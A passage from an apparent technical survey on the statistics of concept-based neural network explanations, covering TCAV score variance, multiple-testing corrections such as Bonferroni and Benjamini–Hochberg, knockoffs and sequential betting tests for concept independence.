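| 1 | 0.66 ± 0.48 | 0.98 ± 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.57 ± 0.22 | 0.81 ± 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.55 ± 0.16 | 0.74 ± 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.52 ± 0.07 | 0.61 ± 0.07 |

In the left column, splitting reduces the scatter and the distance from 0.5 by the same factor. The expected vote is about a third of a standard deviation above 0.5 in every row, so splitting doesn't help the analyst tell whether the concept has a positive effect. In the right column, splitting makes this harder. The expected vote is 3.2 standard deviations above 0.5 with one run and 1.6 with 50. Going from one run to five slightly increases the scatter, because a vote that was almost always 1 becomes uncertain.

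The two papers use different measures of success. Wenkmann and Garreau want a score that stays the same when someone repeats the analysis with different random images. If that were the only standard, a constant score of 0.5 would be perfect. Schnoor and colleagues want the score to be close to the right answer about the sign of the sensitivity, so both scatter and bias count as errors.

Wenkmann and Garreau divide only the random pictures, whereas the procedure that Schnoor and colleagues analyse also divides the concept pictures. This difference weakens the objection. In the example with 30 striped and 300 random pictures, suppose the true sensitivity is 0.3. A single CAV trained on all the pictures then gives a positive sensitivity 93% of the time. Dividing only the random pictures over five runs lowers this to 88%, while dividing both sets lowers it to 75%.

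Random pictures are also usually plentiful for image models. If the analyst can draw a new full-sized random set for each run, averaging reduces the scatter without adding bias, though it takes more computing time. The dispute matters most when examples are scarce, as in medicine, or when the analyst splits the concept pictures to get independent runs.

Both papers attribute the remaining noise to the jump in the vote at zero. Wenkmann and Garreau end by calling for more stable variants of TCAV.

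### Experiments with textures and birds

The earlier version of the α-TCAV paper tested the logistic score on a ResNet-50 with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". Schnoor and colleagues repeated each analysis 50 times, with a budget of 1,000 examples each time. They first divided the sensitivities by their root mean square so that α would mean the same in every layer. With α = 1, the variance was 8% to 13% of that of averaged runs, but the scores moved toward 0.5. Lower variance alone is not evidence of a better score, because a small enough α can make the variance arbitrarily low.

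Computing one α-TCAV score took about 2 seconds, compared with about 11 seconds for an average over 50 runs.

Another of these experiments increased the total budget and found that the variance of the ordinary score stayed level while that of the smooth scores fell as 1/N. The design favours α-TCAV because the smooth scores used all the examples, while the ordinary score used only 50 at every budget, so its variance would not be expected to fall. A fair test would give the ordinary score the full budget too.

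The current version adds an experiment on CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species labelled with attributes such as wing colour. Schnoor and colleagues used ten attributes as concepts and scored them for ten classes, with three random seeds. They trained CAVs on 40, 160 or 400 examples and redrew the examples 250 times, so they could measure the variation between samples directly.

The ranking of the concepts hardly changed when the smooth score replaced the ordinary one. This is plausible because Φ always rises with the derivative, so a concept with many images that have clearly positive derivatives does well under either score. An analyst who only wants to know which concepts rank highest therefore gains little from α-TCAV, except that it takes less computing time than averaging over runs. The graded votes matter more when the analyst interprets the score itself, for example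 to decide whether 0.6 differs from 0.5.

In the bird experiment, Schnoor and colleagues also found an error that smoothing can't correct. They compared two reference directions for the attributes, one from the pooled photographs and one balanced across species, and the two differed. If most of the photographs with a certain wing colour show gulls, the pooled direction also contains other features of gulls. Balancing the species reduces the influence of those features.

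A CAV trained on random draws from the pooled photographs approaches the pooled direction as the sample grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pooled direction has a sensitivity of 0.1, the balanced one has a sensitivity of −0.1, and the noise has standard deviation 1/√N. With κ = 1, the expected vote rises from 0.67 at N = 40 to 0.92 at N = 400. More data strengthens the vote for a sign that is wrong for the attribute itself, because the standard error accounts for random sampling but not for the choice of photographs to sample from.

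### What a score near 1 leaves open

A score near 1 does not show that a concept matters more than an arbitrary one. Suppose the rest of the network is linear and the "concept" consists of random pictures. Every class image then has the same ratio S/SE, which approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the class score with κ = 1 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About one in ten such concepts scores above 0.9. Testing a real concept therefore still requires a permutation test, with the same κ for every shuffle.

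The flat prior also prevents α-TCAV from answering one of the most common questions about a concept, which is whether it has any effect at all. The prior gives no weight to a sensitivity of exactly zero, so the posterior can favour a positive or a negative sign but never "no effect". A vote of 0.5 may come from a sensitivity close to zero or from a CAV trained on too few pictures.

Dividing by the standard error removes the units of the derivative, so the score is not an effect size either. The derivatives of the invented concepts "striped" and "grassy" have the same signs but differ in size by a factor of 1,000. If every derivative has a standard error of 0.05, the class score with κ = 1 is 0.95 for "striped" and 0.51 for "grassy". This difference lasts only while data are scarce. With 10,000 times as many examples, the standard error is 0.0005 and "grassy" also scores 0.95, although its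 effect on the zebra logit is as small as before. The mean derivative, or the change in the output after a realistic step, still has to accompany the score.

α-TCAV also does not adjust for the number of scores an analyst computes. If an analyst tested 20 meaningless concepts in five layers of the linear kind, on average ten of the 100 scores would be above 0.9 and another ten would be below 0.1.

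## Testing many concepts, layers and classes

An analyst usually computes more than one p-value. *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* examined whether a network that classifies brain recordings uses activity in particular brain areas to recognise left-fist movement. It defined ten concepts, one for each of five areas in each hemisphere, and tested each one in five layers. That makes 50 tests for one class, and each additional class would add 50.

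If all 50 null hypotheses are true, testing at the 0.05 level produces 2.5 false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate, where a family is a set of tests that the analyst considers together.

The TCAV paper's Bonferroni correction accounts for only two hypotheses, so it hardly helps with a family of tests this large. Nicolson and colleagues use a stricter significance level of 0.01, which helps more, but not enough.

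| Level for each of 50 tests | False positives on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 0.025, as in the TCAV paper | 1.25 | 72% |
| 0.01, as in Nicolson and colleagues | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 5% |

Kim and colleagues' chart for the class "ping-pong ball" shows tests of four race concepts in ten layers of GoogLeNet. Even if every null hypothesis were true, these 40 tests would produce one false positive on average at a significance level of 0.025.

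### Choices that count as tests

An analyst may run more tests than they publish. Suppose an analyst collects five sets of striped pictures and reports only the one with the smallest p-value. If the tests are independent and there is no real effect, the chance of a significant result is 23%. If the analyst also picks the best of five layers, the chance rises to 72%. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Discarding a picture set because it "didn't work" also raises the chance of a false positive, as does changing the classifier or the pool of random pictures after seeing the scores.

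Researchers can get a different TCAV result by choosing a different layer. *GCAV* (2025), which proposes a way to make scores agree across layers, reports that the concept "striped" had extremely high TCAV scores in some layers of the image classifier MobileNetV2 and was nearly absent in others. Someone who chooses the layer after seeing these scores can support either conclusion about whether the concept matters to the model.

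Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, tested nine concepts in the four blocks of a network that detects a weakly pumping heart. The first block had the highest score for six of the nine concepts, so they used its features to sort patients into clusters. This is a reasonable way to choose a block, but the highest scores tend to be too high. If four blocks have the same long-run score and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest measured score is on average about one standard deviation above the long-run score.

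An analyst can avoid the bias from picking the best result by fixing the layer and the concept set in advance, or by choosing them with half of the pictures and testing with the other half. With only 30 concept pictures, splitting leaves 15 for each step. In one experiment, Rane and colleagues trained models on five overlapping folds of the data and called an effect significant only if the largest, and so least favorable, of the five p-values was below the corrected level.

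Rahman and colleagues wrote a rule for TCAV into their code before running it. In networks trained to detect one concept, that concept had to have the highest mean score of the seven concepts tested, and its scores had to differ significantly from those of random CAVs, in at least six of eight settings. If each concept were equally likely to rank first and the settings were independent, a concept would meet the ranking requirement alone by chance about once in 5,000 attempts. But the settings overlap heavily because they combine two layers, two kinds of concept set and two groups of target images. If all eight settings always ranked the same concept first, the chance would be one in seven.

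### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction compares each p-value in a family of K tests with 0.05/K. The family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, is never more than the sum of the tests' separate false-positive chances, so it is at most K × 0.05/K = 0.05.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It has four steps:

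1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value with rank j the threshold j × 0.05/K.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Reject that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values.

The table applies both methods to ten invented p-values, from five concepts each tested in an early and a late layer. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005 in every row.

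| Rank | Test | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | striped, late | 0.0008 | 0.005 | significant | significant |
| 2 | striped, early | 0.004 | 0.010 | significant | significant |
| 3 | grassy, late | 0.012 | 0.015 | no | significant |
| 4 | dotted, early | 0.021 | 0.020 | no | significant |
| 5 | grassy, early | 0.024 | 0.025 | no | significant |
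| 6 | fenced, late | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | dotted, late | 0.12 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | dusty, early | 0.35 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | fenced, early | 0.58 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | dusty, late | 0.81 | 0.050 | no | no |

Without a correction, six results would be significant. Bonferroni leaves two and Benjamini–Hochberg leaves five. The p-value for "dotted" in the early layer is just above its Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, but the result is still significant under that method because the next larger p-value passes its own threshold.

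An analyst needs to control the family-wise error rate if even one false positive would do harm, as with a report that a classifier relies on race. If the results are a shortlist for further experiments, controlling the FDR is enough because a few false leads are acceptable. The FDR guarantee applies to the whole list of significant results, so an analyst who runs Benjamini–Hochberg on 50 concepts and then publishes only the significant ones about gender has no guarantee for that selection.

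### Tests that are not independent

TCAV tests share a network, class images and often concept images, so their results may be correlated, and the 92% above is only a reference point. In experiments by Pfau and colleagues, for example, six of seven concepts had effects with the same sign across layers.

Suppose 50 tests were so closely linked that they always gave the same p-value. The chance of at least one false positive would then be 5%, but the average number would still be 2.5, because all 50 results would be false positives in 5% of cases. Dependence makes false positives cluster, so a concept's significant results in five layers may all come from the same chance event.

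Concepts depend on each other too. Kim and colleagues note that the CAVs of related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from orthogonal. Relative CAVs, which contrast each concept with its competitors, can create negative dependence. For example, with three textures, each CAV could be one texture's average activation minus the mean of the other two averages. Before rescaling to length 1, the three vectors sum to zero, so the three sensitivities at any image also sum to zero. They can't all be positive, and low scores for two textures force a high score for the third.

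Comparing every concept with the same random CAVs also makes the tests dependent on one another. If those CAVs happen to average a TCAV score of 0.3, every concept that scores 0.5 appears to have a positive effect. The risk is larger when the random CAVs share an image set. Rahman and colleagues contrasted one fixed random set with other random sets in all 20 null runs, so any peculiarity of that set affects the whole comparison group.

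Bonferroni is valid under any dependence between tests, but it is stricter than necessary when they are positively related. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but not for the three textures. A more cautious version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, works for any dependence by dividing all the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 2.9 for ten tests and 4.5 for 50. In the table above, only "striped" in the late layer would stay significant, one fewer result than with Bonferroni. *Pancancer modelling predicts the context-specific impact of somatic mutations on transcriptional programs*, a study of gene regulation in tumours, used this version on permutation p-values and accepted an FDR of 10% to 25%, depending on the number of samples.

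### How many shuffles many tests need

With 50 tests, Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.001 or less. The smallest p-value possible with 500 shuffles is 1/501, or about 0.002, so no concept can pass, however strong its effect. With 999 shuffles, the smallest is exactly 0.001, so a concept can pass.

The number of CAVs grows with the square of the number of tests, because there are more tests and each one needs more shuffles. Fifty tests with 999 shuffles each take about 50,000 CAVs, and 100 tests with 1,999 shuffles each take about 200,000. Pfau and colleagues gave this as a reason for testing five layers instead of all of them. Extra classes add less computation, because an analyst who tests "stripes" for zebras, lions, leopards and tigers, as *E-TCAV* does, can score the same shuffled CAVs on each class.

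With the minimum number of shuffles, a concept can also fail the test by chance. Suppose that its p-value would be 0.0005 with unlimited shuffles. With 999 shuffles, it passes only if no shuffled score is as extreme as the real one, which happens 61% of the time. With 9,999, it passes if at most nine are as extreme, which happens 97% of the time.

Benjamini–Hochberg needs fewer shuffles if several concepts have real effects. With 50 tests, the threshold for the second-smallest p-value is 2 × 0.05/50 = 0.002, so 500 shuffles are enough if at least two tests reach the smallest possible p-value.

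Another option is to treat all the layers of one concept as a single test. For each shuffle, the analyst gives the pictures the same shuffled labels in every layer, trains a CAV in each and keeps the most extreme score. Dividing each score's distance from 0.5 by the spread of the shuffled scores in that layer prevents layers with widely scattered scores from dominating. The analyst then compares the real scores with the distribution of these extremes, which accounts for the dependence between layers. The Bonferroni correction only has to cover the ten concepts, so the significance threshold is 0.005. Reaching it takes 199 shuffles per concept, or about 10,000 CAVs in total.

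When each comparison requires training a whole network, a study may have too few networks for even one test to reach significance at the 0.05 level. With 18 shuffled-label networks, the lowest p-value Rahman and colleagues could get was 1/19, or 0.053, so they describe their comparisons as percentile checks instead of tests at the 0.05 level. Correcting for 50 such tests would require 999 networks.

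### When correction does not help

Every correction assumes that the original p-values are valid, meaning that a true null hypothesis gives a p-value below 0.001 at most once in 1,000 tests. TCAV's t-test does not meet this condition if the analyst wants to know whether a concept matters more than a meaningless one. In the negative controls for RCAV, the t-test's rejection rate was still 100% after Bonferroni correction.

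A stricter significance level also barely helps in the idealised layer from earlier, where every score is 0 or 1. With 500 runs, lowering the level from 0.05 to 0.001 reduces the share of meaningless concepts that pass from about 88% to about 79%. Bonferroni uses the 0.001 level when testing 50 concepts, so if all 50 were meaningless, about 40 would still pass. About 44 would pass Benjamini–Hochberg, because the many small p-values raise its threshold.

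*Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* used the Mann–Whitney test instead of the t-test. The Mann–Whitney test compares ranks and does not assume normally distributed scores, but the runs still share a concept set.

### Searching through random directions

Multiple testing can also serve as a search method. In *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, Janik and Sankaran (2022) aim to find directions that matter to a network without first collecting pictures of a concept. They compare the task to genetics, where researchers screen thousands of genes, expecting few to be related to a disease.

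Their basic proposal draws many candidate directions at random and gives each a p-value. It compares the candidate's TCAV score T with the scores T*ᵢ of J reference directions, also drawn at random:

p = (1/J) Σᵢ 1(T*ᵢ ≥ T)

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then selects the discoveries. Janik and Sankaran found two difficulties with this. Every candidate needs its own reference directions, because sharing them would make the tests dependent. The p-values also degenerate when all the derivatives in a class are positive, because the score is then 1 and, they write, the p-value must be zero.

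That is true only if no reference direction also scores 1. The formula counts ties, so p is 0.5 if half of the reference directions score 1, which happens when the rest of the network is linear. Either way, all candidates that score 1 are tied.

A deeper problem with the proposal is that candidates and reference directions come from the same distribution, so a candidate's score is equally likely to have any rank among the reference scores. The null hypothesis "this is a random direction" is therefore true for every candidate, and a valid procedure at a level of 0.05 should find no significant candidate in at least 95% of searches.

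Janik and Sankaran therefore changed both the statistic and the method. They replaced the TCAV score with the standard deviation of the sensitivities across all inputs. This takes magnitudes into account, but it measures how much an effect varies, not its average size. For the invented concepts compared earlier, the standard deviation is 0.87 for "striped" (2 in 95 pictures and −2 in five) and 2 for "dusty" (2 in half of the pictures and −2 in the rest). A direction that raised the output by the same amount for every input would have a standard deviation of 0.

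The new method is the local false discovery rate, which applies to a single value of the statistic instead of a whole list:

local FDR(z) = π₀ f₀(z) / f(z)

Here f is the distribution of the statistic over all candidates, f₀ is its distribution over uninteresting ones, and π₀ is the share of candidates that are uninteresting. The method assumes that most candidates are uninteresting and estimates f₀ by fitting a curve to the bulk of the data. For example, if the fitted curve predicts two directions in some range and 20 fall there, the local FDR is 0.1. A discovery is now a direction that stands out from the others. But if the statistic naturally has a longer tail than the fitted curve, the method flags ordinary directions in that tail.

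Janik and Sankaran tried this on 2,000 simulated points in a square. One class was a small disc in the centre, and the other two were the regions above and below the horizontal midline. They trained a network with 20 hidden units and screened 500 random directions in the space of those units. The directions selected for the upper and lower classes mostly ran vertically, across the border between the two, while those selected for the disc pointed many ways. The shapes of the classes would suggest this result, but the false positive rate can't be calculated because the simulation didn't specify which directions were truly irrelevant.

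The method searches for directions but does not confirm that they represent a named concept. Janik and Sankaran compare it to exploratory data analysis. Someone must inspect the inputs along a selected direction to interpret it. If those inputs suggest "stripes", testing that idea requires striped pictures and class images that were not used in the search.

### What some applied studies report

The table shows how four applied studies dealt with multiple tests. They are too few to show what is typical.

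| Study | Tests | Runs | Threshold | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues (2026), skin cancer | 56 per classifier: 7 concepts in 8 settings | 20 | not stated for TCAV | Benjamini–Hochberg within each group of 7 concepts |
| Lee and colleagues (2025), heart function | 36: 9 concepts in 4 blocks | not in the main methods section | 95% confidence intervals | none in the main methods section |
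| Obadic and colleagues (2024), income and liveability | no significance test for 7 concepts in 2 tasks | not stated | none | none |
| *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (2023) | 100 in three experiments: 25, 25 and 50 | 50 | 0.05 | Bonferroni within each experiment |

Two of the four studies corrected for multiple tests, but neither treated all its TCAV tests as one family. The EEG study limited the family-wise error rate to 5% in each of its three experiments, so the chance of any false positive across all three is at most 15% if the p-values are valid. Rahman and colleagues applied Benjamini–Hochberg separately in each of eight settings. If all the null hypotheses were true and the settings were independent, the chance of at least one false discovery per classifier would be 34% at a level of 0.05. They also required six of the eight settings to agree, which offers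 some protection.

Obadic and colleagues mainly present the sensitivities of individual images, which have no p-values to correct. Lee and colleagues give each score a 95% interval, such as 0.978 to 0.990 for left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, and call that score statistically significant. On average, one or two of 36 such intervals would miss their true value, even if the method for calculating them were exact. The number of tests probably doesn't explain the significance of a score as high as 0.984. How random directions score in the same network block matters more.

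A small study has fewer tests to correct for. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) tested the concepts "polyp" and "instrument" for the classes "normal" and "abnormal", using 20 pairs of example sets. Only "polyp" was significant, with a score of 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones in every pair. These two results are nearly the same finding, because a step that makes one of two classes more probable makes the other less probable. When the researchers showed the scores to five gastroenterologists, one was unsure how the scores' accuracy would change if more concepts were included. Adding concepts would leave the existing scores unchanged but raise the chance that at least one concept is significant by accident.

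*Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* does not use TCAV, but it shows how a large study can openly define its family of tests. It lists 153 statistical tests in 37 analyses and classifies 95 as confirmatory and 58 as descriptive. It applies one Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 0.05 to all 95 confirmatory tests. It also reports results for two alternative families, so readers can check whether a conclusion depends on the choice of family.

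## Tests that ask whether the prediction depends on the concept

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help if the p-values come from testing the wrong hypothesis. Some researchers have therefore dropped the TCAV score and instead test the explicit null hypothesis that the concept is statistically independent of the network's output or of the class label. Their tests need a concept value for every image, a number that measures how strongly the image shows the concept.

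### Marginal and conditional independence

Two quantities are marginally independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third quantity if, once the third is known, knowing one gives no further information about the other.

Suppose half of all pictures show stripes, and 80% of the striped pictures but only 20% of the others show grass. A network gives every striped picture a zebra logit of 2 and every other picture 0, whether or not there is grass.

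| Pictures | Average logit with grass | Average logit without grass |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Striped | 2 | 2 |
| Not striped | 0 | 0 |

Across all pictures, grass predicts the logit, so the two are marginally dependent. Grass makes no difference among striped pictures or among unstriped ones, so the logit is conditionally independent of grass given stripes. An analyst using a marginal test would conclude that grass matters. A conditional test would prevent that conclusion only if the analyst had included stripes among the concepts.

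Independence is also different from zero sensitivity, as Teneggi and Sulam (2024) prove for linear classifiers in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*. Suppose the logit equals a layer's first activation and the concept direction points along the second. Then the sensitivity S(x) is zero for every image. But if the two activations rise and fall together across images, the concept value still predicts the logit, and a marginal test can reject the null hypothesis.

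### Knockoffs: a synthetic rival for each concept

Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, test all the concepts at once. They study classifiers that first turn an image into a list of concept values and then predict the class from those values with a linear model. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the data in two and train the part of the network that produces concept values on the first half.
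2. Compute the concept values of every image in the second half.
3. Generate a synthetic copy of each concept, called a knockoff, without looking at the class labels.
4. Fit one linear model that predicts the label from the real concepts and the knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero.
5. For each concept j, subtract the absolute coefficient of the knockoff from that of the real concept: W_j = |b_j| − |b̃_j|.
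6. Select every concept whose W_j is at least τ.

Swapping any concepts with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the values unchanged. A knockoff of "grassy" therefore has the same correlation with "striped" as "grassy" itself, but it adds no information about the label beyond what the real concepts provide. If a real concept also adds no information beyond the other real concepts, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative.

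This symmetry gives an estimate of the number of false positives. Useless concepts should land above t about as often as below −t, so the count below −t indicates how many useless concepts lie above t. The threshold is

τ = min { t > 0 : (1 + number of W_j ≤ −t) / (number of W_j ≥ t) ≤ q }

where q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate (FDR).

Suppose 12 concepts have W values of 3.1, 2.6, 2.2, 1.9, 1.5, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.9, and the analyst sets q to 0.2.

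| t | Concepts at or above t | Concepts at or below −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 2 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 1 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The smallest observed value that meets the condition is 1.2, so the procedure selects six concepts. With q = 0.1 it would select none, because the 1 in the numerator means that at least ten concepts must pass together. In a study of seven concepts, the procedure therefore can't select any at that level, however strong the effects are.

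### Colour in a digit classifier

Xu and colleagues first tested the procedure on artificial labels that they generated from only a few of the concepts. They took the concept values from CelebA, a set of 202,599 face photographs with 40 annotated attributes. With q = 0.1, the knockoff procedure kept the FDR below 0.1. Selecting every concept with a nonzero coefficient in a penalised regression, without knockoffs, gave an FDR above 0.1 in most settings.

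With real labels, the procedure selected over 80% of the concepts produced by standard concept learners. In one task, the network had to recognise handwritten digits with random-looking colours added, and the selected concepts included colour and brightness. Xu and colleagues call these false positives. They may be correct selections by the procedure's own definition, because it counts a concept as unimportant only if its coefficient in the best linear model is exactly zero, and learned concepts nearly always contain some information about the label.

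They penalised nonzero coefficients while the network was still learning its concepts. The procedure then selected far fewer concepts and left out colour and brightness. For digits, the selected concepts predicted the class as well as the full set did, but for gender in CelebA, a gap in accuracy appeared as the penalty grew. Because the penalty changes the classifier, the shorter list describes a new model and doesn't correct the explanation of the old one.

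The results apply to a classifier built from concepts and to the true labels of the images, so they do not show which concepts an arbitrary trained network uses. An analyst could replace the labels with such a network's outputs, but would still need concept values for the network's inputs and realistic knockoffs of those values.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to a language model, Pythia-70M. The candidates were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's activations into many mostly inactive features. With q = 0.1, the procedure selected 129 of the 512 most active features in one layer as related to whether a film review was positive. Here too, the response variable was the true label, so the model may not use the selected features.

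The guarantee is also doubtful here because Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution. One selected feature was active in only 5% of sentences, and a normal distribution can't reproduce a feature that is usually exactly zero. Enkhbayar interprets strongly negative W values as a sign of misleading features, but half of all useless features should have a negative W by chance.

### Betting against independence

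Teneggi and Sulam test a fixed network, which need not be linear, and use its own output Ŷ for one class. Their concept value Z_j is the projection of an image's activations onto a concept direction, which can be a CAV or the vector that a vision-language model such as CLIP assigns to a word. They define three null hypotheses:

| Test | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| SKIT | Ŷ is independent of Z_j |
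| c-SKIT | Ŷ is independent of Z_j given the values of all the other concepts |
| x-SKIT | For one image, Ŷ has the same distribution among activations that match the image on a set S of concepts as among those that also match it on concept j |

Each test is a series of bets against its null hypothesis. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of K₀ = 1, and each round changes it to

K_t = K_{t−1} × (1 + v_t κ_t)

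The bettor sets the stake v_t, the share of wealth at risk, before seeing the next data. The payoff κ_t lies between −1 and 1 and must average zero if the null hypothesis is true.

SKIT obtains such a payoff by swapping the concept values of two images. If the concept and the output are independent, the swapped pairs of concept value and output are as plausible as the real ones. A function estimated from earlier images scores how typical each pair is of real data, and the payoff is positive when the real pairs score higher. For c-SKIT, swapping would also break the link between the concept and the other concepts, so the test instead replaces the concept value with one drawn at random from those that occur in images whose other concepts have the same values.

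The test rejects the null hypothesis when the bettor's wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the significance level. At a level of 0.05, the threshold is 20. With a constant stake of 0.5 and a constant payoff of 0.4, wealth grows by 20% per round and passes 20 after 17 rounds. With a payoff of 0.04, it takes 152 rounds. Real payoffs fluctuate, so wealth sometimes falls.

### Why the analyst may stop at any time

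Adding data until an ordinary test gives p < 0.05 produces too many false positives. If an analyst checks the result ten times, at evenly spaced points, as normally distributed data accumulate, the false positive rate is about 19%. The betting test lets the analyst check after every image without this problem.

Suppose the null hypothesis is true and the bettor stops on reaching a wealth of 20, or after T rounds at the latest. Every bet is fair, so the expected final wealth is still 1. Wealth is never negative, so the expected wealth is at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20. That probability is therefore at most 1/20, however large T is. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds for any stopping rule that uses only the data seen so far.

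The method can also test several concepts. With 20 concepts and a target FDR of 0.05, the first discovery needs a wealth of 20/0.05 = 400, the second 200 and the third 133. Teneggi and Sulam use a theorem that guarantees FDR control under any dependence between the tests, so the guarantee holds even when the concepts share images and a network.

### What the betting tests found

In simulations with known distributions, all three tests rejected true null hypotheses at most about 5% of the time, and stronger dependence led to faster rejection. A more realistic experiment used images of coloured digits in a four-by-four grid. The number of green fives depended on the number of blue zeros, and the number of red threes depended on the numbers of orange threes and green fives. A ResNet-18 learned to count every kind of digit with over 99% accuracy.

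The output under test was the predicted number of red threes. SKIT stayed within its error rate for blue twos and purple sevens, which had no connection with red threes. c-SKIT also did so for blue zeros, which were connected with red threes only through green fives, when it used a suitable kernel (the function that measures similarity between data points). But c-SKIT needed more data. With 100 images, it ranked the irrelevant blue twos above the relevant green fives.

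The same experiment shows that a rejection leaves open whether the network relies on the concept. A network that counts red threes this accurately presumably does so by looking at the red threes. Green fives predict its answer because the numbers of green fives and red threes in the images are related, and adding a green five to a picture would probably not change the answer. Teneggi and Sulam criticise Grad-CAM, a method that highlights influential pixels, for marking only the red threes, but that may well be the correct result if the question is what the network relies on.

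The experiments with photographs used eight vision-language models. For each of ten animals from the dataset AwA2, Teneggi and Sulam tested ten attributes the animal has and ten it lacks. They compared their tests with a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM), a sparse linear classifier trained on concept values. Agreement is the rank correlation between different models' rankings, with a maximum of 1. The F1 score measures how well the ten highest-ranked attributes match the ten the animal has.

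| Method | Classification accuracy | Agreement between models | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKIT | 99.5% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| c-SKIT | 99.5% | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| PCBM | 95.1% | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Choosing ten of the 20 attributes at random would give an average F1 score of 0.50, so c-SKIT and PCBM were barely better than chance. The network also may not use every attribute that the animal has. The tests had higher accuracy only because they leave the original classifier unchanged, while PCBM replaces it.

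For photographs of birds, x-SKIT reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.93. It had two advantages: it used human annotations instead of concept values computed by the model, and the attributes it had to find are especially common in the bird's species. Matching images on such an attribute raises the share of that species among them, and therefore the average output for the species, regardless of which features the network uses.

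### Is a faster rejection a larger effect?

Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly their tests reject, and argue that this is an advantage over p-values, which don't measure effect size. Rejection time does give more information than whether a result is significant. If wealth grows roughly as e^(ℓt), a test at the 0.05 level rejects after about 3/ℓ rounds, so the rejection time gives an estimate of the growth rate ℓ. But *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) treats the growth rate as a measure of a test's power, which is different from effect size.

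How quickly the test rejects depends partly on its settings, including the kernel and the rule for setting the stakes. In one simulation, c-SKIT with a linear kernel failed to reject however strong the dependence was, while with another kernel it rejected faster as the dependence grew. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026) compared several rules for setting the stakes on the same problems. Its new rule detected more effects by a given sample size than the one Teneggi and Sulam use, including in SKIT.

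Using the same settings for every concept removes this problem within a study, but two others remain. A rare concept takes a long time to detect even if its effect is large, because if it occurs in 1% of images, a sample of 400 contains only about four examples. The tests with photographs also set the kernel's scale from the distances between observed values, so multiplying every output by 1,000 would leave the rejection time unchanged. A network whose logits hardly vary can therefore give the same rejection times as one whose logits vary widely.

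Rejection speed is therefore a reasonable way to rank images by how much evidence they provide about a concept, for one output and one set of settings. It isn't an effect size, and Teneggi and Sulam acknowledge that guarantees about rejection times remain an open question.

### What these tests assume

TCAV needs example pictures of a concept and the network's gradients. It doesn't need concept values for the class images or a model of how concepts occur together. Knockoffs and conditional betting tests depend on such a model, and any useful conditional test needs some assumption about the distribution of the data. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) cites a theorem of Shah and Peters which shows that, for continuous data, a conditional test that controls false positives under every possible distribution can't detect any dependence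 more often than its significance level.

Teneggi and Sulam sample a concept's value from images with similar values of the other concepts. To have enough images, they weight the images so that about 2,000 effectively contribute. For Imagenette, which has 9,469 training images, this is equivalent to about a fifth of the training set, so many of the "similar" images may not be very similar. As the effective number grows, the conditional test turns into a marginal one and starts to reject for concepts that merely correlate with important ones. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) studies how a wrong assumed distribution affects the guarantees of a related test for input features.

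Both approaches also assume that a concept value measures only the concept. In the example with stripes and grass, suppose the stripe value is wrong in 10% of pictures, whether or not they contain grass. Among pictures marked as striped, the average logit is then 1.95 with grass and 1.38 without. Grass helps identify the pictures with wrong stripe values, so a conditional test with enough images rejects the null hypothesis even though the network ignores grass.

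*Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) describes how replacing the variable that a test holds fixed with a numerical representation of it can destroy conditional independence. The researchers used a language model to generate text for which the null hypothesis was exactly true, and every representation they tried biased the ordinary test. TCAV has a similar weakness because a CAV for stripes may partly point toward grass. Testing for independence instead of counting derivatives doesn't correct the CAV's direction.

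### From named concepts to groups of units

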